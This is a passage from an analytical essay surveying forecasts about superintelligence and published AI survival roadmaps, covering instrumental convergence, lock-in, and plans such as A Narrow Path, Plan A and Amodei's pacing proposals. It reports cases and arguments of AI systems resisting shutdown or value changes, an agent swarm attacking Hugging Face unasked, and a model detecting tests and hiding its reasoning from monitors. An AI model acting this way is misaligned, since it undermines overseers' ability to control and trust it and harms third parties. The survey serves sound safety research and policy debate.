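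After Vinge softened "unknowable" to "less understandable", he and Hanson mostly agreed that the future would become harder to understand, and Hanson moved the dispute to how quickly this would happen. In *Singularity* he wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that the world of our descendants in a billion years is hard to imagine. Vinge expected a change of that size within a few years of the first superhuman AI because, as Hanson understood him, progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. Hanson replied that progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without speeding up progress much. Finney answered that computers might still have done too little of the world's thinking to make a difference. That was a fair answer in 1998, and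 it leaves the question open.

### What physics and mathematics rule out

The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of the 1998 commentators, argued that people can predict something about the future whenever they have reason to think some possibilities are more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but anyone who followed the campaign could see that it was very likely. By this standard, even ruling out some possibilities counts as a prediction.

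Nielsen's plainest example is the speed of light. If special relativity is right, a signal that travelled faster than light could carry a message into the past, and physicists have no evidence that messages can be sent into the past. A superintelligence that leaves Earth in January 2030 therefore can't affect anything near Proxima Centauri, the closest star to the Sun at 4.2 light-years, before the spring of 2034. This prediction depends only on relativity. It would fail if relativity breaks down under conditions no experiment has reached, as Newton's theory did at high speeds.

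People can keep discovering limits long after they know the underlying laws. In 1982 two groups of researchers noticed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. They needed only elementary facts physicists had known since the 1920s. Nielsen concluded that even without knowing what technology a superintelligence will have, scientists could learn much more about what it can't do.

Mathematics also sets limits. Nielsen's example is a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. A circuit is a network of simple logic gates, and a computer can find its output by evaluating the gates one at a time. In the succinct version, a short description defines a huge circuit. If each gate has a label of 100 binary digits, there can be 2^100 gates, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A machine that checked a billion billion gates a second would need about 40,000 years. Mathematicians have proved that no ordinary program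 can always avoid this kind of growth in running time.

Researchers strongly expect that no fast quantum method exists, but they haven't proved it, so Nielsen went too far in writing that the proof also covers quantum computers. The theorem concerns only methods that work for every description. A superintelligence may need the answer for only one circuit, which might have a shortcut, or it may find a plan that doesn't need the answer.

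Vinge accepted the general point. He recalled claiming somewhere, possibly through a fictional character, that a post-singularity world could attain any goal humans can state and objectively measure. He agreed that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals nobody can attain.

Nielsen conceded that such limits are arguably not very interesting, and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about future politics or economics. The limits are of little help to a survival plan because physics allows a superintelligence both to cure every disease and to kill everyone.

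### What almost any goal would require

A forecast that a capable machine will achieve its goals is nearly useless if nobody knows what those goals are. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 proposed a way around this, the thesis of instrumental convergence. It holds that agents with very different goals might seek some of the same means, just as people driving to very different places may all begin by filling the tank.

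Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists the usual candidates for convergent goals, which are goals that help achieve many different ends. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to survive, because it can't fetch coffee or make paperclips after being shut down. A machine that wants many paperclips should also resist attempts to make it want fewer, and it will find resources, information and greater intelligence useful. An article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) concludes that this convergence makes superintelligent machines "slightly more predictable".

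A simple count shows why the idea is attractive. Suppose a machine has 100 possible outcomes. In one, it is switched off today, and it can reach the other 99 only by staying on. If its favourite outcome is equally likely to be any of the 100, there is a 99% chance that it prefers to stay on. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved more general results of this kind.

This prediction assumes that the machine has goals about the future and acts on them efficiently. It also relies on an assumption about which goals are likely. Most of the recent criticism concerns the reasoning that if something is useful to the machine, the machine is likely to pursue it.

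In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to seek. A billion dollars would help him with many of his projects, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, since he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, because that would delay the delivery.

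Gallow then asks what a rational machine would choose if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. It is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. With three or more options, small biases appear, including one towards options that leave less to chance.

Suppose one option is certain to lead to one outcome, while two others each have four equally likely outcomes. The machine might love or hate the certain outcome, but its feelings about four outcomes will partly cancel out, so the other options are less likely to seem very good or very bad. In Gallow's model, if desires follow a bell curve, the typical size of an option's value is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. This square root is 1 for the certain option and √(4 × 1/16) = 0.5 for each of the others. The certain option then comes out best about 40% of the time, and each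 of the others about 30%.

Gallow also finds biases towards keeping one's present desires and towards options that leave more choices for later, but none towards survival, self-improvement or resources in themselves. Survival can even conflict with leaving less to chance, because a new and disruptive machine may make the future less certain by staying on. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft he posted for discussion, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular case.

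Gallow's result depends heavily on the probability distribution from which he draws a machine's desires. He assumes that how much the machine wants one possible world is independent of how much it wants any other. This is unrealistic, because a machine that wants a world with a million paperclips will probably also want one with a million and one. Gallow reasonably invites critics to propose a better distribution. But nobody builds machines by drawing desires at random, and he grants that training a machine for a task may well make it want to do that task. Until someone can describe the goals that training produces, a count of "most possible goals" is weak evidence for or against convergence.

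Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), attacks an earlier step. He argues that the thesis needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the two kinds he examines can support dangerous convergence. On one kind, an act promotes a goal by making it more likely, so the account must specify what the act is compared with. Suppose a delivery robot has a 95% chance of arriving on time if it leaves now, a 90% chance if it first buys a faster van, and no chance if it stays in the garage. Buying the van promotes the delivery compared with staying in the garage but hinders it compared with leaving now.

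Tarsney defends part of the convergence thesis, finding that power is a convergent goal in a precise sense, but he proves that no measure of power in that sense can rank every pair of options. If one option gives a machine a fortune and another gives it an army, which one makes it more powerful may depend on its goals. This problem largely disappears for an agent that could gain absolute power, because it could then bring about whatever outcome it prefers. The thesis may therefore be most useful for predicting the behaviour of machines that already have a good chance of taking control of everything, and less useful for the weaker machines that would probably come first.

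Even a machine that seeks power might stop well short of ruling the world. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help him achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to show that many machines would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control. Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems show this.

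Some of Thorstad's evidence is weak. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that the model could recognize what people find unacceptable, but an agent can know this without caring about it. As he notes, a system that wanted to disempower people would have little reason to announce its plan, so a dangerous machine might give the same reply.

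He is right that the step from "useful" to "catastrophic" needs its own argument, but planners can take convergence seriously without it. Tarsney notes that if a tendency to seek power is common among possible goals, developers shouldn't be extremely confident before release that a particular machine lacks it. This claim is much weaker than a prediction of catastrophe, but it is enough to justify some precautions.

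### When machines compete

A shopkeeper who charges twice as much as the shop next door will lose customers, whatever either owner believes. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson uses this kind of reasoning to predict what a world full of artificial minds would be like. He imagines that people learn to copy human brains into computers before they can build other kinds of human-level AI, then applies standard results from economics and other social sciences to the copies, which he calls ems.

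His best-known prediction is that wages will fall to roughly the cost of making and running another em. If an em can do a job that pays $10 an hour, and another copy costs $1 an hour to make and run, anyone who makes a copy gains $9 an hour. More copies therefore appear, and employers can offer less, until pay falls to roughly $1. The argument doesn't require knowing what any em is thinking or how it will do the job.

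This prediction assumes that many independent owners compete and are free to make copies. If a government limited copying, or one organization controlled all the computers, that authority could set wages as it chose. Ems copied from the same person might also refuse to undercut one another. In his 1998 comment, Bostrom agreed that economic rationality would make some behaviour predictable in a world of many competing agents, but he suspected that there might be only one agent.

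Hanson's minds are also copies of people, so much of what psychologists know about humans would still apply to them. His argument about wages depends very little on psychology, so it might hold for other machines. His predictions about how ems would live and organize themselves depend on it much more, and would be less reliable for minds not copied from humans.

If the wage forecast is right, people who live on wages should acquire land or shares beforehand. But that advice works only if their property rights are still respected afterwards, which is a prediction about politics.

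In 1998 the philosopher Max More argued on economic grounds that change would be gradual. He expected that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of others to achieve anything, and would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organizations. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford also thought that superhumans would depend on the rest of humanity for physical power. Vinge disagreed, because he found it plausible that superhumans would soon have their own infrastructure. A machine that has to buy its electricity has a reason to keep its suppliers alive, but it loses that reason once it can generate its own.

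### The values of the first superintelligence

If there is only one dominant agent, a forecaster might do better by asking what it values. Bostrom proposed a version of this idea in 1998, which he called the track hypothesis. He argued that people will create the first superintelligence, so they should be able to influence its values. In his view, it won't change its most fundamental values by itself, and it can use its advanced technology to make the world conform to them. So there may be a fairly small number of "tracks", one for each value that the most influential people are likely to hold at the time. Each track leads to the world that contains as much of its value as possible.

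Bostrom recognized that knowing a superintelligence's goals would leave much unpredictable. Someone who knew that its goal was to maximize pleasure might be unable to work out what arrangement of matter would do that, or to imagine what living in the resulting world would feel like.

A more serious problem is the assumption that the machine has the values its creators intended. In 1998 Bostrom treated accidentally giving it other values as a possible but serious mistake. He thought a superintelligence that wanted only to turn the universe into park benches was possible, but he found it hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build one. By 2014, in a passage that Gallow quotes, he called existential catastrophe the "default outcome" of creating superintelligence. The track hypothesis is compatible with this later view, but it is no longer useful as a forecast, because if training can produce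 values that nobody chose, a survey of what influential people want doesn't show which tracks are likely.

The hypothesis also depends on the machine keeping its values. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that rationality doesn't require this. An agent that drops a goal isn't neglecting the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. This is a good reply to the view that changing one's goals is always irrational, but it is less convincing for a machine that thinks ahead. If a paperclip maximizer considers an update that would make it want staples, it can foresee that accepting the update will lead to fewer paperclips, and it still wants paperclips when it decides.

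Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made a more careful case for persistence in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). Lock-in occurs when some feature of the world, such as who holds power or which values rule, lasts for a very long time. Past rulers couldn't achieve it because they died, their successors had different values, and rivals overthrew them. Finnveden and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove these obstacles. An institution run by AI systems could store a detailed record of its values, use exact copies as successors, and pursue the same values for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

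Digital copying makes such periods conceivable. Suppose an institution keeps 5 copies of its values, each with a 1% chance of corruption in a year, and every year it replaces all of them with the version that most copies share. The values are lost only if at least three copies fail in the same year, which has a chance of about 1 in 100,000. Over a million years, such a loss is almost certain. With 11 copies, at least six must fail in the same year, and the chance of this happening at any time in a million years is about 0.04%.

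The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A shared flaw, or a saboteur with access to all of them, could ruin every copy at once. Even a perfect record would not settle how to apply the values to situations its writers never imagined. Courts still argue about what the American constitution requires, even though its text survives intact. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could store whole minds as well as documents and consult them about new cases. The institution would still need enough power to defeat every rival, or an agreement that the rivals would keep.

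They argue only that lock-in would be technically feasible. This is a weaker claim than Bostrom's hypothesis that the world is likely to settle on one of the tracks. To turn their claim into a forecast, someone would have to estimate how likely it is that anyone gains so much control and wants to use it this way.

Vinge imagined a future in which it might be unclear whose values persist. In a 1996 essay that he attached to his reply, he compared post-human minds to bacteria, which exchange genes across very different types, and to companies, which merge and split. Machine minds might join together for a hard problem and later break into smaller ones. He gave this as a reason to prefer "singularity" to "horizon" in the later discussion, since a horizon suggests that the same traveller keeps going. This is only a scenario, but it challenges both lock-in and instrumental convergence, which usually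 assume an agent that stays the same long enough to protect its goals.

### From a coarse prediction to a choice

These predictions are coarse. They concern which constraints will hold and which broad outcomes would be stable if they came about. Even when correct, they may not help someone choose between two actions, because that requires knowing how the outcomes would differ.

Instrumental convergence can sometimes guide a decision even when a machine's goals are unknown. Suppose a company is building a powerful machine and has to decide how to switch it off in an emergency. The cheaper design sends the command through software that the machine can edit. The other cuts the power through separate wiring that the machine can't reach. The company doesn't know what goals training has produced, but it has a reason to choose the separate wiring, because many different goals would give the machine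 a reason to disable the software. If the machine turns out not to resist being switched off, the company has spent extra money on wiring it didn't need. The wiring might not stop a superintelligence, which could persuade someone not to use the switch, but it could still help with the less capable machines that come before.

The prediction of lock-in is much harder to use. Suppose another company is sure that the values of the first superintelligence will last forever, and it is deciding whether to hurry. At its present pace, it has a 40% chance of finishing first and, if it does, a 50% chance that the machine has the values it intended. If the company counts a rival's victory as a failure, its chance of success is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. Hurrying would raise the chance of finishing first to 60% but leave less time for safety work. If the chance of getting the values right falls to 30%, the chance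 of success is 18% and the company should keep its present pace. If it falls only to 35%, the chance of success is 21% and the company should hurry. The company would have to estimate the effect of lost safety work to within a few percentage points, and knowing that the values will last forever doesn't help it make that estimate.

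## What the published survival roadmaps propose

David Wood, who has chaired meetings of the London Futurists since 2008, defines the singularity partly by outcomes that are "practically impossible to foresee", yet he wants people to prepare for it. In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a chapter from one of his books, he compares the singularity to a terrorist's nuclear bomb with a trigger that depends on radioactive decay, so that nobody can predict when it will explode but the devastation is predictable. This is a fair reply to people who think nothing can be done about unpredictable events. But people don't agree on what would count as disarming superintelligence, as they do with a bomb.

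Wood's own answer is a list of 21 principles in *The Singularity Principles*. Among other things, he wants developers to look out for rare but extreme outcomes, reject opaque systems, and plan how they will manage surprises. He also wants work halted if developers don't uphold the principles. Most of this advice would suit genetic engineering equally well, as Wood intends, and it requires few forecasts. The list is not a roadmap, because the principles aren't ordered so that later ones build on earlier ones.

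Other authors have committed themselves to more definite plans.

### Making people smarter

Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was probably an easier route to superhuman minds than building them from nothing. The human brain already contains solutions to the hardest problems, whereas AI researchers would have to find out what a mind is before building one. Amplification would also let people take part in the change.

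Vinge listed projects that computer science departments could start immediately in 1993, including entering teams of humans and computers in chess tournaments, writing programs that take guidance from their users as well as giving it, and designing networks that make a group more effective than its individual members. He thought the Internet, as a combined human and machine tool, was progressing faster than anything else on the list and might bring about the singularity first.

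Direct links to the brain would take longer. Vinge wrote that even a link carrying only 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only choose from menus. Tapping the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but surgeons would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place a huge number of electrodes very precisely.

These projects require little from governments or rivals. Vinge did not estimate how likely they were to help, how to measure their progress or when to abandon them. He did report a reviewer's warning that amplifying individuals would create a sinister elite. He added that humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, so a machine designed from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced person.

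The chess proposal was tried in 1998, when Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. For some years such teams could beat the best programs playing alone, but chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds very little. If other fields follow the same course, amplification gives people only a temporary advantage, and a plan based on it needs a further step for when that advantage ends.

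Vinge's best case also leaves it unclear what counts as survival. He hoped that humans would become their own successors and be kind to anyone who stayed unaltered. But a mind that lives indefinitely has to keep growing, and he doubted that it would still feel much fellowship with the person it once was.

### Buying time by agreement or by threat

Vinge dismissed bans because he expected someone else to build the machine first. *A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, is an attempt to design a ban that would avoid this. Its authors assume that AI could cause human extinction and look for a response that would prevent it for at least 20 years. They propose three phases:

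1. Safety: countries immediately pass laws and create institutions that stop anyone from developing AI that people can't control.
2. Stability: international institutions keep these measures from collapsing because of rivalry between states or secret projects.
3. Flourishing: scientists learn to measure intelligence and to engineer AI that is safe by design, so that transformative AI can stay under human control.

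The roadmap calls for stopping first on the grounds that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than people. The order also makes sense, because a national ban would be hard to keep if other countries carried on. But the plan requires lawmakers to act in every country that could build the technology, rival states to accept some form of inspection, and scientists to finish their work before the arrangement breaks down. According to the roadmap's summary, the measures should work "with correct execution", but it gives no estimate of how likely that is.

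*A Narrow Path* mainly aims to prevent superintelligence, so it needs fewer forecasts about superintelligence than most plans do, but it does need forecasts about governments. People have at least some record of forecasting what governments will do, although that record gives no strong reason to expect 20 years of cooperation. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, dated March 2025, similarly proposes preventing both AGI and superintelligence and building other kinds of AI.

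In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang relied less on agreement and more on deterrence. They argued that a state that sees a rival about to gain dominance through AI has good reason to sabotage the project, first by hacking and, as a last resort, by attacking data centres. The threat of sabotage therefore gives each side a reason not to seek dominance. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also wanted states to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to strengthen themselves, for instance by making more chips at home.

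Deterrence is appealing because rivals do not have to trust each other. But they must notice a dangerous project, roughly agree on what counts as one, and act before it succeeds. That might be possible if the decisive advance takes a year and requires several enormous buildings. In a hard takeoff of less than 100 hours, the advance could be complete before a government had agreed on what the evidence showed. A false alarm could also start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

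The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, combined an agreement with precautions against cheating in Plan A, published in July 2026. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it, describes the plan on his blog in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. The United States and China take joint control of new AI chips, track down the existing ones and move them into data centres that both can inspect.
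2. From the early 2030s, companies train more capable models there, under a ceiling that both governments raise together.
3. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the greatest human experts, and set these AI systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI want what people intend.
4. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as nuclear launches. Superintelligence comes afterwards.

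The group did not want to wait much longer than this because agreements break down. Alexander mentions the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. Better chips and algorithms would also make secret projects easier. The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country hiding the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them.

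Simple arithmetic suggests where that estimate might come from. A computation that took all of a country's chips three months would take a hidden 1.5% of them almost 17 years. But if software efficiency kept tripling every year, as it recently has, the hidden chips could match the current capacity of all the country's chips in under four years. The ten-year estimate would hold only if software improved much more slowly in secret, or if the dangerous level were far above what today's chips can reach.

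Alexander calls Plan A a wish list rather than a prediction. In the story, Americans make only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart them when there is something to gain. If the plan is sound, it shows that a wise government might have a way to survive the singularity, but not how likely such a government is.

### Slowing down without stopping

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed something less drastic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published that September. He wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to make them safe. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

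1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying that everyone complies.

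Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Amodei called on governments to require it of other companies. The second step needs government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The third depends above all on China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that Amodei also supports limits on advanced chip sales to China because he does not want a slowdown to let it overtake the United States and its allies. These limits may protect the lead that makes a slowdown feasible, but they also give Chinese officials a reason to doubt the offer.

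Amodei argued for acting now because AI had started to help build its successors and progress had sped up drastically since the summer. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole Internet.

Some outside evidence supports the first reason. As Dean Ball reports in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, the testing organization METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Ball, who works at OpenAI, also reports doubts about the finding. Anthropic had removed a good deal of data from the public version, and its spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities.

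Amodei thinks that calls to pause AI made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. He compares studying AI's risks with that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn what goes wrong, so he believes that even "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the danger, though he doesn't say by how much.

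Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk also endorsed the proposal, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he then said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first worry, because a company can still use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

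The US and Chinese governments, on which the second and third steps most depend, were less welcoming. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Even so, the White House later agreed with China to set up a hotline for AI incidents.

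Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, objects to letting the industry supervise itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to go public. Amodei had compared his evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies in his summary of the piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, a power that evaluators who are there by invitation lack.

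Amodei partly answered this objection on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he outlined a law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block the training, internal use or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait.

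Suppose a company takes six months to produce each new generation of models. A 90-day wait would lengthen this to nine months at most, and probably less, since the company could keep working with its older model. Even if every wait delayed progress by the full 90 days, four waits would be needed to gain one of Amodei's extra years.

Under the proposed law, an agency would also block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei doesn't propose values for the thresholds. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks building AI safely is possible, or how he would find out if it weren't. Anthropic's promise to stop is much weaker without a description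 of the evidence that would trigger it.

Mowshowitz also thinks the promise of giving evaluators employee-like access has been only partly fulfilled. The companies have let evaluators in, but they have trade secrets to protect and have not given them full access. If he is right, even the step that needed no one else's permission has been harder than it looked.

Some critics think this approach does not go far enough. In *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, Alex Amadori of ControlAI responded to an earlier essay by Amodei, arguing that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI everywhere, not just its release. Amodei's later proposals cover development, but he still considers a full halt neither feasible nor desirable.

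### Leaving the rest to AI systems

Plan A has AI systems do most of the work on alignment. This idea goes back at least to Good's docile machine of 1965. OpenAI made it the centre of a research programme in July 2023, committing a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team aimed to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years.

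The team aimed to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, and then run many copies of it. To do this, the researchers wanted to find ways to train models on tasks that people can't judge unaided, and to check the resulting system for hidden problems. They also planned to deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their methods would catch them.

The programme ended after ten months, when Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained that safety had come second to new products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. The plan had depended on OpenAI's continuing support and had no fallback if that support ended. The programme's end is little evidence either way about whether an automated alignment researcher is possible.

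The idea has survived because it has advantages. People would only have to align a system about as capable as themselves, which is presumably easier than aligning a superintelligence. That system would draw on knowledge that today's planners don't have, and copies of it could do centuries of research in a few years. A planner who can't foresee the solution can still plan to build something that will search for it. This avoids Popper's problem of having to make a discovery to predict it.

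A schedule that includes "AI systems solve alignment" does not explain how they will do it. They also might not finish in time, because the same systems can speed up the work that makes AI dangerous. *The Checklist*, an essay by the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, describes a period in which AI greatly accelerates both capabilities and safety research. Suppose safety needs five more years of research at today's pace, while dangerous capabilities are three years away. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, the safety research takes six months and dangerous capabilities arrive in less than four.

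The helpers therefore need to speed up safety work more than everything else. Amodei's waiting period would allow this for two or three months, because companies could use the new model only for safety research. Plan A's pause would allow it for years. The pause is based on the view that alignment is probably solvable but not in three months, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the plan.

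People also have to know whether the helpers' answer is right. Suppose AI systems propose 100 methods of aligning a superintelligence, and ten of them work. Human reviewers approve nine of those ten, but also a fifth of the faulty ones. They end up with nine working methods and 18 faulty ones, so an approved method is twice as likely to fail as to work. The odds get worse if the systems are trying to make faulty methods look good.

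Alexander accepts that this is a bootstrapping problem, since people would be using systems they don't fully trust to find out how to trust them. Plan A addresses this by confining the AI systems at first. Guards search everyone who leaves the data centres, and the network connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour, and people read the written reasoning the models produce as they work.

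Recent evidence counts against relying on that last safeguard. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), Luisa Rodriguez describes safety tests of OpenAI's model Astra. Around half the time, the model could tell it was being tested, and when testers told it that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less. Plan A predicts that monitoring will work better once companies stop racing. That may be right, but nobody has shown it for systems as capable as the greatest human experts.

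Confinement is also better at preventing escape than at preventing bad advice, because a system locked in a data centre can still give its operators a flawed method for aligning its successor. Plan A proposes using the first results to make the systems more trustworthy before relying on them for more, and it aims eventually for a kind of AI that mathematicians can prove things about. That would make checking far easier, provided people can first state in mathematical terms what they want to prove.

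The handover of 2040 goes further, because it gives AI systems authority as well as research. Alexander argues that once the systems are fully aligned, the remaining dangers come from people, such as a leader who launches nuclear missiles for no reason. An AI system in control of the missiles could refuse to launch them. Ball opposes giving AI systems any such authority. He supports using AI to speed up AI research, but thinks humans should keep practical control of AI companies and other human institutions, however much progress they give up by doing so.

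Much of this disagreement depends on how certain people can be that a system is aligned. An aligned system's veto protects people from their own worst leaders, but if they have misjudged the system, they may be unable to revoke the veto. Granting it is therefore very different from starting a research programme, which a company can close after ten months.

### The plans side by side

| Plan | Steps before superhuman AI | Steps after it | Main assumption | Stated fallback |
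|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Amplify human intelligence alongside AI research | Only a hope of kind treatment | People can influence how the change begins | None |
| Superalignment | Build an automated alignment researcher in four years | None | People can check research they couldn't have done | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | Stop uncontrollable AI, make the measures international, develop a science of safe AI | Outside the three phases | Governments can hold the line for 20 years | Revise the plan |
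| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Deter rivals, keep AI from terrorists, strengthen the economy | Little detail | Rivals can detect and disrupt each other's projects in time | Harsher sabotage |
| Plan A | Share control of chips, pause at expert level, have AI work on alignment, hand over a veto | AI and governments plan the future together | The two powers can monitor nearly all chips | Wait longer, until 2100 if necessary |
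| Amodei | Admit evaluators, coordinate among democracies, then worldwide | Outside the three steps | Extra time makes AI much safer | Stop if safe AI proves impossible |

The published roadmaps propose almost nothing for the period after superhuman AI arrives. This is sensible for anyone who believes they can't see that far ahead, and most of the roadmaps are meant to settle the important questions beforehand. But some decisions may have to wait until afterwards, including how to divide new wealth and who should govern.

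Forethought recommends an aim for that period that doesn't require choosing one ideal society in advance. People would try to build institutions in which better arguments win out over time and which nobody can easily overturn. The essay presents these features as provisional, and also warns against solving problems one at a time with no overall aim. The proposal gives a general direction, which might survive surprises that would ruin a detailed plan.

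### Why write a plan at all

Few of these roadmaps claim to offer a complete answer. *A Narrow Path* says that nobody has one, that it was written because no other known plan covered the whole problem, and that it is expected to improve. ControlAI has since published a further plan for putting its principles into practice, and in *Designing the DIP* it argues that plans should be public and address the entire problem.

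A commenter on *A Path to Human Autonomy*, a plan posted on the forum LessWrong, wanted everyone who works on alignment to write down a route to survival. The commenter thought this would sharpen vague ideas and help people direct their limited efforts better. Alexander calls Plan A a "floor" because, when a politician proposes a ban on data centres or weaker safety rules, voters can ask where the proposal leads and whether it is at least as good as Plan A. He also borrows the economist Milton Friedman's argument that real political change happens in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes it.

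There is thin evidence for these benefits. Altman matched Amodei's commitment to evaluators soon after the essay appeared, and later that month the White House and leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that, according to Amodei, recommends similar steps. The essay seems to have helped rivals coordinate, but Altman also said that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of AI for weeks, so the company might have done something similar anyway.

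Plans have also changed in response to events and critics. Amodei's September essay relied heavily on voluntary action, but about ten weeks later he asked for binding rules and a waiting period of a specified length. Superalignment is a less encouraging example because OpenAI abandoned the programme instead of revising it. But the team had announced a deadline and a share of computing power, so outsiders could at least see what the company had given up.

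Writing down assumptions seems to be the best-supported benefit of roadmaps. Plan A publishes its figure of 98.5%, so anyone can dispute it or work out what happens if software keeps improving. *AI 2027* contained enough dates and measurements for its authors to grade it within a year. Amodei's capability thresholds don't have values yet, so nobody can tell whether a model has already crossed one.

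## How uncertainty adds up across a plan's steps

*A Narrow Path* has three phases and Plan A has four steps, and in both plans the later stages depend on the earlier ones. Anyone who wants to know how likely such a plan is to work needs the chance that every step succeeds. For a plan with n necessary steps, this is

P(all) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(n given all earlier steps)

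where "P(2 given 1)" means the chance that step 2 succeeds in those cases where step 1 has succeeded. If every factor is 0.8, a six-step plan succeeds with a chance of 0.8^6, or about 0.26. Ten steps at 0.9 give about 0.35. For a ten-step plan to have an even chance, each step needs a chance of about 93%.

No factor can be greater than 1, so adding another necessary step can't raise the product. This is the conjunction rule: the probability that two things both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one.

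### Why a longer story seems likelier

People often break this rule. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) described Linda to 142 students as an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination, then asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose the second answer.

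Professional forecasters made the same kind of error. At a congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. No forecaster saw both questions. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and more than three times as high, 0.47%, for the invasion and suspension together.

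Tversky and Kahneman think this happens because people find it easier to judge how likely a diplomatic break would be after an invasion than how likely both events are. The chance of a break after an invasion is fairly high, which raises their estimate for the two events together. The invasion also supplies a reason for the break, which makes the story more convincing. Similarly, "governments sign a treaty after an AI disaster frightens voters" may sound more believable than "governments sign a treaty", although it is less probable. In his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky asks readers how many such details their favourite futurist adds.

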